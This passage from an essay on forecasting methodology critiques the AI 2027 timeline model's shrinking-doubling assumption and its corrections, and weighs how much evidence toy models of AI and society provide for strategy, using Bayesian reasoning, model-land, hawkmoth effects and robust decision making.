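Ten doublings take 26 months, 20 take 35, and 50 take 39.8. As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks toward zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. The starting task length doesn't appear in the sum, so an AI that starts with one-second tasks reaches an infinite horizon on the same day as one that starts with one-year tasks.

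If H₀ is the starting horizon, the horizon after t months is

H = H₀ / (1 − t/40)^6.58

where 6.58 is ln 2 divided by −ln 0.9. The denominator is zero at t = 40. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Steady doubling never produces one, because the horizon then grows at a rate proportional to H. Here it grows at a rate proportional to H^1.15, and any power above 1 leads to infinity in a finite time. So a small change in functional form guarantees a finite date.

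With the forecast's own figure of 4.5 months, the singularity comes after 45 months, in December 2028. The table shows how many months the horizon takes to reach different lengths, leaving out steps 5 and 6.

| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months if doublings stay equal | Months if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 | 37 |
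| 1,200 years (top of Lifland's range) | 23 | 104 | 41 |
| Infinite | no limit | never | 45 |

Nobody knows how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Raising the requirement from ten years to 1,200 adds 31 months to the forecast if every doubling takes the same time, but only 4 months if each takes 10% less time than the last. In the second case, the date depends mostly on the length of the first doubling, 4.5 months, and on the 10% reduction. The singularity would come after 90 months if the reduction were 5%, and after 450 months if it were 1%.

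### titotal's tests

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model's equations and code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). He pointed out that the curve reaches infinity whatever the starting horizon. A Reddit user had already changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

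If each doubling takes less time than the last, the model's central values oddly imply that an AI starting with a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds needs 44 months to reach 15 minutes, then less than one more month to reach ten years.

titotal accepted that a formula can break down eventually and still be a good approximation for a while, but he wanted evidence that this one was. Lifland and Jurkovic had offered a few arguments. One was that, for people, going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks seems a bigger step than going from one month to two. titotal doubted this, and doubted it more for AI systems, which learn from examples that are plentiful for short tasks and scarce for long ones. Another was that companies had been releasing models sooner after training them. He showed that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, so it counted against them, and they withdrew it.

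He also fitted the shrinking curve to METR's 11 data points, along with another accelerating curve that has the same number of parameters but never reaches infinity. The two fit about equally well. By 2030, the first gives an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six defensible curves from the same data, with dates for a superhuman coder ranging from mid-2026 to never. One of the six, in which each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, has already failed. It put the superhuman coder in mid-2026, but in August 2026 the AI Futures Project was still forecasting when AI would automate coding.

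His most productive test was to run the model backward. The formula for how much AI speeds up research gave a value of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean AI was slowing research, but Jurkovic himself guessed that chatbots had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. The central curve, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, also fit METR's past measurements poorly.

Two of his findings concern how the forecast was presented. The second method included a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation never used it and instead took dates that the forecasters had entered by hand. The graph that the AI 2027 team had shared as the scenario's prediction also did not come from the model. In its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%. The team had plotted the results of new AI systems on this graph and counted a good match as weak evidence for the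 forecast, but a match with the graph couldn't support a model that hadn't produced it. Lifland agreed that the graph was not representative.

### What the authors changed and what they kept

The team paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. It published its full answer in December 2025 as *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025). The poor match with the past was largely due to a bug. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the program had AI speeding up research by a factor of 3.06 instead of the 1.87 Lifland had intended. Fixing the bug delayed the median by about nine months. The shrinking curve then matched past horizons much better, and the steady one matched them worse. The team said it had been lucky, because it hadn't compared the curves with past horizons before publishing.

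With all the corrections, Lifland's median from the first method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

They did not accept the nanosecond test. In their view, how easily the horizon doubles depends on what the AI can already do, so a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling, chosen so that the doubling time is still 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes. By that rule, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its first doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. This is a good answer, but the horizon still becomes infinite 45 months after it reaches 15 minutes.

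For the infinity itself they now had a proper argument.

1. Developers will eventually build an AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length.
2. METR measures a task by how long it takes people, so no task would be too long for such an AI, and its horizon would be infinite.
3. If a finite amount of progress in computing power and algorithms is enough to build it, the horizon has to reach infinity at some finite point. Steady doubling can't do that.

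In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic mentioned this idea in a footnote and said it was unclear whether horizons would ever become infinite. By December, the team thought they should have given shrinking doublings a probability above 45%.

The third step is sound, but the second is open to doubt. If an AI's success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, it drops below 80% at some length, and the horizon is finite however good the AI is. The AI 2027 forecast treats this as less likely but possible. A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that a superhuman AI needs only a horizon longer than any task one person could complete in a lifetime. Steady doubling every 4.5 months would extend the horizon from 15 minutes to a 40-year career in just under seven years.

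Even if the whole argument holds, it doesn't establish when doublings start to shrink, or by how much. They could stay equal until the horizon was years long. Lifland tested his intuitions by estimating how hard different doublings would be before he looked at what his estimates implied. The estimates implied that the formula speeds up too much at short horizons. He kept the formula because he found no better one that was equally simple, but he lowered the central value for the shrinkage per doubling from 10% to 8%.

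So the argument gives some support to an eventual infinity, but the date comes from a percentage that nobody has measured. The date is therefore built into the model's assumptions, like the permanent loss in the skill model.

The best evidence since then for shrinking doublings comes from software tasks whose results are easy to check. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that each doubling on these tasks is already easier than the last, because an AI that notices and repairs its mistakes can keep going indefinitely. On many other tasks, AI systems still make mistakes that they have trouble recognizing. The argument explains why doublings might shrink, but the claim that they are already doing so is the group's judgment, and most of a research engineer's work is harder to check.

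### The model that replaced it

The replacement, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), appeared on the last day of 2025. Its first milestone is less demanding, an "automated coder" that could replace a company's whole coding staff. The model still extrapolates METR's time horizons, but each doubling depends on progress in computing power and algorithms, which can slow if companies run short of chips, money or researchers. By default, each doubling still requires less progress than the last, though users can keep the requirement constant. The model also covers the stage after coding is automated, when AI learns to choose which experiments are worth running.

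| When | Basis | Milestone | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | First method | Superhuman coder | August 2027 |
| April 2025 | Overall judgment | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| May 2025 | First method, revised | Superhuman coder | February 2029 |
| December 2025 | First method, bug also fixed | Superhuman coder | November 2029 |
| December 2025 | New model | Superhuman coder | 2032 |
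| December 2025 | New model | Automated coder | Late 2030 |
| December 2025 | Overall judgment | Automated coder | Mid-2032 |

With every parameter at its central value, the new model puts the arrival of a superhuman coder five years later than the old model's curve in which each doubling took less time than the last. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to AI speeding up research less before coding is automated, partly because the old model ignored that software improvements get harder to find. Slower growth in computing power and staff accounts for another year, and the computing power needed for experiments accounts for one more. New parameter values add about one year, including 0.6 years because 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than the old central values implied.

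Events explain a little over half a year of the five-year shift in the forecast, and better modeling explains most of the rest. The forecasters also say that improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence did. This is a fairly serious problem for anyone who used the first model, because the same people put mostly the same facts through two models eight months apart and got dates five years apart.

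Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, also ran the new model with a constant doubling time and his own values for everything else. The model then put the automated coder's arrival in 2034, five years later than with a shrinking doubling time. With the faster doubling time of about 4 months seen since 2024, the arrival date was 2030.

### What the grades test

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%. The scenario has its superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At the lower pace, those 23 months would become 35, moving the date to March 2028. The higher pace would put it in late 2027. Both dates are much earlier than Lifland's own medians, so he clearly doesn't expect the rest of the scenario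 to unfold at either pace.

These grades average over the whole scenario, including company revenues and valuations, which the timeline model doesn't predict. They also depend on how the graders measure things. One of the least successful predictions was about uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up research work. The AI Futures Project explained on its blog that it had lowered its estimate of uplift at the time the scenario came out, because a METR study had since found that AI tools slowed people down. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its earlier estimate for early 2025. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that this revision was the main reason for uplift's very low score, and that AI companies' revenues were ahead of the scenario.

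We can't learn much about the equation from the grades either, because the two curves start out almost identical. These are the horizons they give, starting from 15 minutes with a first doubling of 4.5 months.

| Months after March 2025 | Doublings stay equal | Each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 hour | 1.1 hours |
| 18 | 4 hours | 7 hours |
| 27 | 16 hours | 104 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |

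At the end of 2025 the curves differed by less than 10%, far less than the uncertainty in the measurements. At 18 months, in September 2026, the gap is larger, but a constant doubling time of 3.7 months would also give 7 hours, and 3.7 months is well within the forecasters' range of 2.5 to 9 months. A horizon measured on one date therefore can't distinguish the curves. We would need to see the doubling time keep shrinking, and to rule out other causes.

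The doubling time seems to have shortened since 2024. Kokotajlo leaned against counting this as support for the curve with shrinking doubling times, because other benchmarks also sped up, including ones that nobody expects to follow such a curve. He thought a more likely cause was that companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, at a rate they couldn't sustain. He also worried that METR would have more or less given up measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost much more to build and to time people on. If so, the measurements would stop just when the curves separate.

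Events test the parameters a little better, since the slow growth of the 80% horizon was a reason to change them. But a forecaster who can adjust a dozen numbers can always blame a miss on one of them. The forecast also assumes that neither governments nor companies deliberately slow AI down. If a company paused its work and the superhuman coder arrived later than forecast, nobody could tell how much of the delay was due to errors in the model.

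The forecasters' judgment has done best so far. In April 2025 Lifland's overall median was 2030, later than either method gave, because he expected the models to contain errors he hadn't found. They did, and he later wrote that 2030 looked closer to the truth than his preferred model's December 2028. But he judged this against his own newer model, and no superhuman coder had arrived by then, so both dates could still prove wrong.

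His team's latest forecast, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, reports slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. It also begins to use uplift and revenue as evidence alongside METR's horizons. That should help, because a forecast that rests on several trends is less exposed to an error in the shape of one curve.

### Whether readers relied on the model or the story

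The scenario reached far more people than any other model in this literature. In a passage quoted by titotal, its authors reported almost a million visitors to the website within weeks, and talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy think tank. A YouTube video about the scenario drew millions of views. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project, uses the phrase "AI 2027 worldview" for the idea that automating AI research leads to a surge in AI capabilities and so to risks for humanity. People who work on policy have heard of the scenario, but a talk at a think tank is weak evidence that it changed any policy.

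A few readers did use the model, including the Reddit user with the nanoseconds. Another, who wrote *The practical value of flawed models* in reply to titotal, ran the code with the probability of shrinking doublings set to about zero because the curve looked suspicious. Few of the million visitors are likely to have done anything similar. Most probably read the story and took the appendices as reassurance that somebody had done the calculations. titotal suspects that this combination made AI 2027 go viral, and he has seen people base life decisions on it.

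AI 2027 did not present the calculations as that reliable. Its first page compares the scenario to war games about Taiwan, which help armies prepare even though nobody expects a real war to follow the script. A disclaimer added in December 2025 states that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

Many readers took the story's date for the authors' prediction, which is the clearest sign that they relied on the story rather than the forecast. The forecast's overall medians were 2028, 2030 and 2033. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a post on how its forecasts had changed, subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings". The May 2025 revision, which moved Lifland's median by 18 months, appeared on the forecast's page that June, but the superhuman coder in the story still arrived in March 2027.

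## How much weight such models deserve in strategy

Few readers of AI 2027 ran its model, but a government, AI laboratory or funder that bases a strategy on such a model needs to know what it is relying on. The table compares the seven models, including the one about skill and delegation from *The enrichment paradox* (2026).

| Model | What follows from it | Assumption that carries the result | Evidence for the assumption | What people have used it to recommend |
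|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segregation (Schelling) | Fairly mild preferences can divide a city | Preferences are strong compared with chance, and people don't accept a wide range of mixtures | Surveys and some records of moves | Not inferring people's motives from a map |
| Economy and state | In one version of three, a temporary shock costs people their influence for good | Rebuilding almost stops when people have little influence left | None | Nothing (an invented illustration) |
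| Ocean circulation (Stommel) | Two opposite flows can be stable under the same conditions | The flow is proportional to the density difference | Partial, from detailed ocean models | Monitoring the Atlantic and preparing for a collapse |
| Skill and delegation | Full dependence on AI is stable however weak the AI is | People who delegate everything never take tasks back | Studies show that unused skills fade, but not this | Watching for slow recovery as a warning |
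| Decisive coalitions (Moon and Boudreaux) | A state in which one coalition decides everything is conceivable | AI gains votes more often than it loses them | None yet | Minimum levels of human participation, and monitoring |
| Knowledge collapse (Acemoglu and colleagues) | Very accurate advice can destroy shared knowledge | Advice is worthless without general knowledge, and effort is extremely elastic | Fewer public questions on Stack Overflow, but no measured elasticity | A cap on accuracy, if necessary after a ban |
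| AI 2027 timeline | The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | A short series of measurements that other curves fit too | No specific policy, though some readers made life decisions |

### What a result is worth as evidence

A correct proof about a model is certain, but how strongly it supports a claim about the world can vary. The reader also learns that a modeler looked for reasonable equations with a particular result and found some. How much this should change the reader's mind depends on how often such a search would succeed if the claim were false.

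Suppose the claim is that people could permanently lose their influence to AI, and a reader gives it a probability of 10% before seeing any model. Let T be the chance that such a model would appear if the claim were true, and F the chance that it would appear if the claim were false. By Bayes' rule, the reader's new probability should be

0.1T / (0.1T + 0.9F)

With T = 0.9 and F = 0.8, this is 0.09/0.81, or 11%. If F is 0.3 instead, it is 0.09/0.36, or 25%. Only the ratio of T to F matters, and when it is close to 1, the reader learns almost nothing from the model.

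The 10% is made up. Kallel and El Louadi point to a long record of similar alarms about technology and the mind. That record is a reason to start with a low number, although earlier technologies could do much less of people's thinking for them.

The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a model's result is if the claim is true than if it is false, is usually close to 1 because modelers choose their own equations. Suppose that any one reasonable version of a model has a 90% chance of showing a collapse if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false, a ratio of 3. A modeler tries one version after another and publishes the first that shows a collapse. If the versions are independent, the chance of finding one within five tries is over 99.9% if the claim is true and about 83% if it is false, so the ratio falls to about 1.2.

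| Versions the modeler is willing to try | Chance of a published collapse if the claim is true | If it is false | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.66 | 14% |
| 10 | nearly 1 | 0.97 | 10% |

An honest modeler who wants to study collapse, but whose equations don't produce one, will naturally think they have left something out and keep working. Readers then see only the last version. It would help if modelers also reported the versions that didn't collapse, because those are evidence too. In the one-version case, a model that failed to collapse would lower the reader's probability from 10% to under 2%.

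In Sahoo's model of policy myopia, the capacity equation is written so that capacity can't rise. Once we accept that equation, the model would collapse whatever society was like, so the collapse isn't evidence about society.

Independent evidence for parts of the model moves the ratio away from 1, because a modeler can't adjust a part that somebody has already measured. Stommel wasn't free to choose how the flow carries salt, so he couldn't have gotten his two stable states if they had depended on a different rule for salt.

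Agreement between independent versions of a model helps even more. If a modeler wrote five independent versions, published them all, and all five ended in collapse, the reader's probability would rise from 10% to 96%. But versions written by the same people from the same story usually share assumptions, so their agreement is far weaker evidence.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) tests its model fairly well but still has this problem. It models people whose skill and reliance on AI affect each other. The model has one attractor if people delegate a fixed share of their work, but it can have two if they adjust the share to how well the AI performs, one with sustained learning and one with lost skill. Two attractors still appear when people misjudge the AI, learn from it or have several skills, and when the AI keeps improving. These changes go well beyond trying other parameter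 values, but they don't include a version in which unused skill stops fading. The paper also describes the model as intentionally stylized and not calibrated to human behavior.

The third thing is a risky prediction, one that would probably fail if the model were wrong. The skill model makes one that nobody seems to have tested. Its first axiom is that learning requires existing skill, so people who have lost nearly everything should relearn very slowly at first. If the speed of learning is proportional to H(1 − H), where H is the skill they already have, they improve about 25 times as fast at half of full skill as at 1% of it. In the version without this axiom, where teachers and books can instruct complete beginners, people improve fastest at the start and half as fast by the midpoint. An employer could find out which version fits one kind of work by testing retrained staff every week.

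### The case for more weight

*Why Model?* (Epstein 2008) begins its case for modeling with the observation that everybody already uses models. Joshua Epstein, who builds computer simulations of societies, argues that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war will unfold is running a model, usually one with hidden assumptions that nobody has checked for consistency. When people ask whether he can validate his model, he likes to ask whether they can validate theirs.

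This is a good reply to someone who rejects every equation about AI and society and then relies on a feeling that people will push back in time. The errors in earlier sections, from Bruch and Mare's code to the AI 2027 timeline, also support it, because they were found only after somebody wrote the assumptions down. A phrase like "mutually reinforcing" is too vague to check for such errors.

Epstein lists sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model, including explaining, finding new questions and guiding data collection. For example, Maxwell deduced from his equations that radio waves should exist, and people looked for them only afterwards. The knowledge-collapse model has already been useful in this way, because without it hardly anyone would have thought to measure how strongly people's effort responds to the reward for learning.

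He also points out that plate tectonics explains earthquakes without allowing anyone to predict the next one. But geologists have a great deal of other evidence that the plates move. A toy model that doesn't predict anything needs other evidence too, and most models of AI and society have none.

The economist Dani Rodrik defends toy models differently in *Economics Rules* (2015). He thinks economists make progress by collecting many small models, each right in some circumstances, and that the skill lies in choosing between them. In a competitive labor market, for example, a minimum wage above the market wage reduces employment. But if one employer dominates a town and has been keeping wages down by hiring fewer people, a modest minimum wage can increase employment. An economist advising on a minimum wage therefore has to find out how much power local employers have. Rodrik calls an assumption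 critical if making it more realistic would substantially change the conclusion, and those are the assumptions to check.

On this view, no single version of the economic and political model has to fit every country. Version 3 might fit a country with strong courts, and version 2 a country without them. This seems right. But economists can compare thousands of towns with different employers, whereas no country has yet gone through the process the versions describe, so for now nobody can choose between them in the way Rodrik recommends.

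The last argument is that high stakes can justify acting on a small probability. If a permanent loss would cost 50 times as much as preventing it, and prevention always works, then prevention is worthwhile whenever the probability of the loss is above 2%. Expecting to learn more later is a further reason for caution. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping an option open then has a value of its own, which a calculation based on average outcomes misses.

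This is a strong argument for caution, but the model adds little to it. Someone who starts at 10% should already pay for prevention, and a model that raises the figure to 11% changes nothing. For someone who starts at 1%, a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the probability to 2.9%, which is enough to justify paying, while the ratio of 0.9 to 0.8 raises it to only 1.1%. So weak evidence changes the decision only for people who are already close to the threshold.

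It is also easy to write a model in which a country that restricts AI falls behind its rivals and permanently loses influence to them. If both losses are possible and permanent, we can't choose between the policies without evidence about which loss is more likely.

### Model-land

Most of the arguments for giving such models less weight come from professional forecasters. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, use "model-land" for the imaginary world in which a model's assumptions hold. Modelers can work comfortably there because everything is well defined and they can prove theorems. It is a mistake to apply a probability or best policy calculated there directly to the real world.

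They distinguish two kinds of forecasting task. In a weather-like task, forecasters use the same model hundreds of times and see how often it was right. In a climate-like task, there may be only one forecast, or the system may change so much that the next forecast needs a different model. Their examples of climate-like tasks include whether a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere, which physicists did calculate, and how the euro would respond if Greece left it.

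For weather-like tasks, testing forecasts against new outcomes shows how far a model can be trusted. For climate-like tasks, experts have to judge this themselves and state their judgment openly. In its 2013 assessment, for example, the UN's climate panel gave the real global temperature in 2100 only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside the range that contained the central 90% of its models' results.

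Whether people will lose their influence to AI is a climate-like question, and the second way out, expert judgement, is hard to use here. The climate panel's experts had far better grounds for judging their models than anyone has for judging a model of influence. Lifland also relied on judgement when he put his overall median later than his models' dates, but there is more evidence about AI progress, since companies release new systems every few months.

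Some parts of the question, though, are like weather forecasting, because predictions can be checked repeatedly against what happens. Many agencies will hand tasks to AI systems and some will take them back. Researchers could forecast how long the staff will need to recover their ability to do those tasks, check the forecast, and forecast again. This could give people a reason to trust a model of that process, but a model of a whole society can't be tested this way.

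Thompson and Smith also warn against adding a mechanism after every surprise. Before 2008, the models that many central banks used had no financial sector, so a banking collapse couldn't happen in them. Adding banks afterwards doesn't make the next forecast reliable, because the next surprise may come from something else that is missing. The same applies to adding a floor or organized resistance to the economic and political model. Each addition is a useful test of whether the old result holds, but it doesn't bring us steadily closer to a forecast.

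Simple models can be useful in strategy. Where experts have to rely on judgment, models of moderate complexity are probably the most informative, because the limits of such models are easiest to see.

### When an equation is slightly wrong

It would be reassuring if a nearly correct model always gave nearly correct forecasts. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, show that it doesn't. Their example is a pond, where r is the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold. The modeler believes that each week

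r(next) = 4r(1 − r)

while the true rule is

r(next) = 0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × 3.2r(1 − 2r² + r³)

One week after starting from the same r, the two rules differ by at most 0.005. If both start at 0.3, they both give 0.99 after three weeks. After eight weeks the modeler expects 0.45, but the true value is 0.35. After ten weeks the modeler expects a nearly empty pond, at 0.04, but it is still about a third full.

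Both rules are chaotic, so a small error in the first fish count would also ruin the forecast, even with the right rule. This is the butterfly effect. Forecasters deal with it by running the model from many slightly different starting points and reporting how often each outcome occurs. Frigg and colleagues tried this with 1,024 starting points. The modeler's probabilities overlapped fairly well with the true ones after two and four weeks, but hardly at all after eight. By then, the modeler would have given high probabilities to things that didn't happen and low ones to things that did. This failure, which comes from the structure of the equation, is called the "hawkmoth effect".

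Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg reply in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017). They accept that small errors in a model's structure sometimes ruin its forecasts faster than ordinary chaos would, but ask how common this is. They consider the fish pond atypical and think people should judge models case by case.

The general argument for the hawkmoth effect, the claim that small errors in a model's equations can ruin its forecasts, has a mathematical gap. It relies on the fact that many models are not structurally stable, meaning that arbitrarily small changes to their equations can alter the overall pattern of their behavior. But a different pattern needn't mean a bad forecast. A pendulum without friction swings forever, while one with a trace of friction eventually stops, yet a model that ignores the friction will still forecast the next hundred swings very well.

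Frigg and Smith (2022) argue in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* that these criticisms fail. But they claim only that structural error limits a model's probability forecasts if the model is structurally unstable, so it still matters which models are unstable. *Climate modelling and structural stability* notes that people use the term "hawkmoth effect" "a bit loosely", which may explain part of the disagreement.

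The dispute matters less for these toy models than it first seems. A model with two variables that change continuously can't be chaotic. Maurício Peixoto also proved in 1962 that nearly all such models are structurally stable, at least when the variables move on a closed surface. The critical-mass version behaves as this result suggests. Adding a floor of 0.004 moves its collapse state from 0 to about 0.03 at a = 0.16 and changes little else, although the larger floor in version 3 removes that state.

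Small errors matter near a bifurcation. The critical-mass version has a good state at a = 0.249 but none at a = 0.251, so anyone using the model to find the highest safe value of a needs to know both a and the equation very precisely.

The bigger problem is that models of society have large errors. Nobody thinks the true rule for political influence differs from P² by only half a percent. Defenders of climate models can say that their equations are nearly right and ask how much the remaining error matters, but people who model influence can't, so winning the argument against Frigg and colleagues would not help them much.

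### Choosing without a trusted forecast

People often have to make decisions before anyone can forecast the outcome. Robert Lempert, a researcher at RAND, developed a method for this called robust decision making, and described it with Steven Popper and Steven Bankes in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). The method starts with candidate policies and then examines how each would perform across many possible futures, whereas the usual procedure is to agree on a forecast and then find the best policy for it.

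1. List the policies that people are considering.
2. Run each one through many versions of the model, including versions that its supporters dislike.
3. Find the conditions under which each policy does badly.
4. Change the policies to protect against those conditions.
5. Ask how likely the remaining bad conditions would have to be before another policy became the better choice.

A water agency in Southern California used the method to check its long-term plan. The plan failed mainly when the climate became much drier, imported water fell more than expected and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could see which parts of its plan needed reinforcing without knowing how likely these conditions were.

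The three versions of the economic and political model can show how such a comparison works. The choice is whether to keep people practicing a task that AI could do alone. Suppose that practice adds 0.02 to the speed at which people rebuild their influence in every version. AI pushes a from 0.16 to 0.30 for a long time, and then a returns to 0.16. The score for each choice is the average of people's influence during the shock and after it, minus 0.05 if people keep practicing.

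| Version | Influence without practice | With practice | Score without | Score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, proportional | 0.70, then 0.84 | 0.71, then 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 2, critical mass | 0, then 0 | 0.08, then 0.81 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 3, floor | 0.08, then 0.81 | 0.40, then 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

Practice is slightly wasteful in version 1 and very valuable in version 2. If one of these two versions is true, a decision-maker should skip practice only if they are at least 90% confident in version 1. Nobody has grounds for that much confidence, so they can choose practice without knowing which version is true.

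The answer is less clear if practice has a higher cost. At a cost of 0.20, practice is worthwhile only in version 2, so someone unsure between versions 1 and 2 should choose it only if version 2 is more than 44% likely. The decision then depends on a probability estimate, which robust decision making was supposed to avoid. The method works best when some option has a low cost and protects against a large loss.

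The method also can't correct for a poor choice of versions. Here every version assumes that practice works. If staff sign off on the AI's decisions without doing the work themselves, practice has no benefit, and skipping it would be better in all three versions. Being able to take decisions back requires much more than signing off. Moon and Boudreaux write that an organization would have to maintain human expertise, institutional knowledge and the means to deliberate.

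Social scientists have a similar dispute about which statistical models to include when they check whether a result is robust. Auspurg argued that results become more reliable if researchers include only "justified" models. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) answer in *Reply to Auspurg* that researchers disagree about which choices are justified. The dispute is harder to settle for models of AI and society because there is less data to rule out any version of a model. A sensible precaution is to let people who oppose a policy add their own versions.

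### Which uses need the most evidence

A model can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. The table orders the main uses by how much evidence each one needs, starting with the least.

| Use | What it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refuting "this cannot happen" | One model of a process that could really occur | Segregation without strong prejudice |
| Choosing what to measure | A result that depends on an unmeasured quantity | How much effort responds to its reward |
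| Finding interventions that help in every version | Versions that really differ, and evidence that the intervention works | Cheap, regular practice |
| Justifying a costly policy | Evidence about which version applies | Strict quotas for human decision-makers |
| Setting a threshold or cap | A tested functional form and measured parameters | The best accuracy for AI advice |
| Forecasting a date | All of that, plus the speed of the process and of people's response | The year in which AI takes over coding |

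Much of this order reflects how much harm a mistake could do. A funder who pays researchers to measure the wrong quantity wastes the grant, but a regulator who sets a cap slightly too high may allow the collapse it was meant to prevent. The first three uses also remain valid under most changes to the equations, while changing one curve can shift a threshold or a date a long way.

Schelling's model refuted a claim that something was impossible. Most models of AI and society show only that nothing we know rules out the outcome, which is enough to justify research.

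*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025 preprint) calls for more research and data collection, international coordination, comprehensive regulation and major interventions in society. These recommendations fall in different parts of the table. A toy model is almost enough by itself to justify the research and data collection. Comprehensive regulation would be expensive and hard to reverse, so governments would need evidence that people don't recover influence by themselves.

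Funders would probably learn more by paying a few agencies to hand a task to AI and then take it back than by paying for another model. The results could rule out some of the versions of these models that researchers now choose between by taste.

AI laboratories would be most likely to misuse a threshold, since it looks like a safety limit. *The enrichment paradox* gives a threshold of 0.85 for AI capability, but by the paper's own equations the simulated society, from its starting point, tips into full dependence at about 0.75. A laboratory that stopped at 0.80 to stay below the threshold would therefore still lead that society into full dependence.
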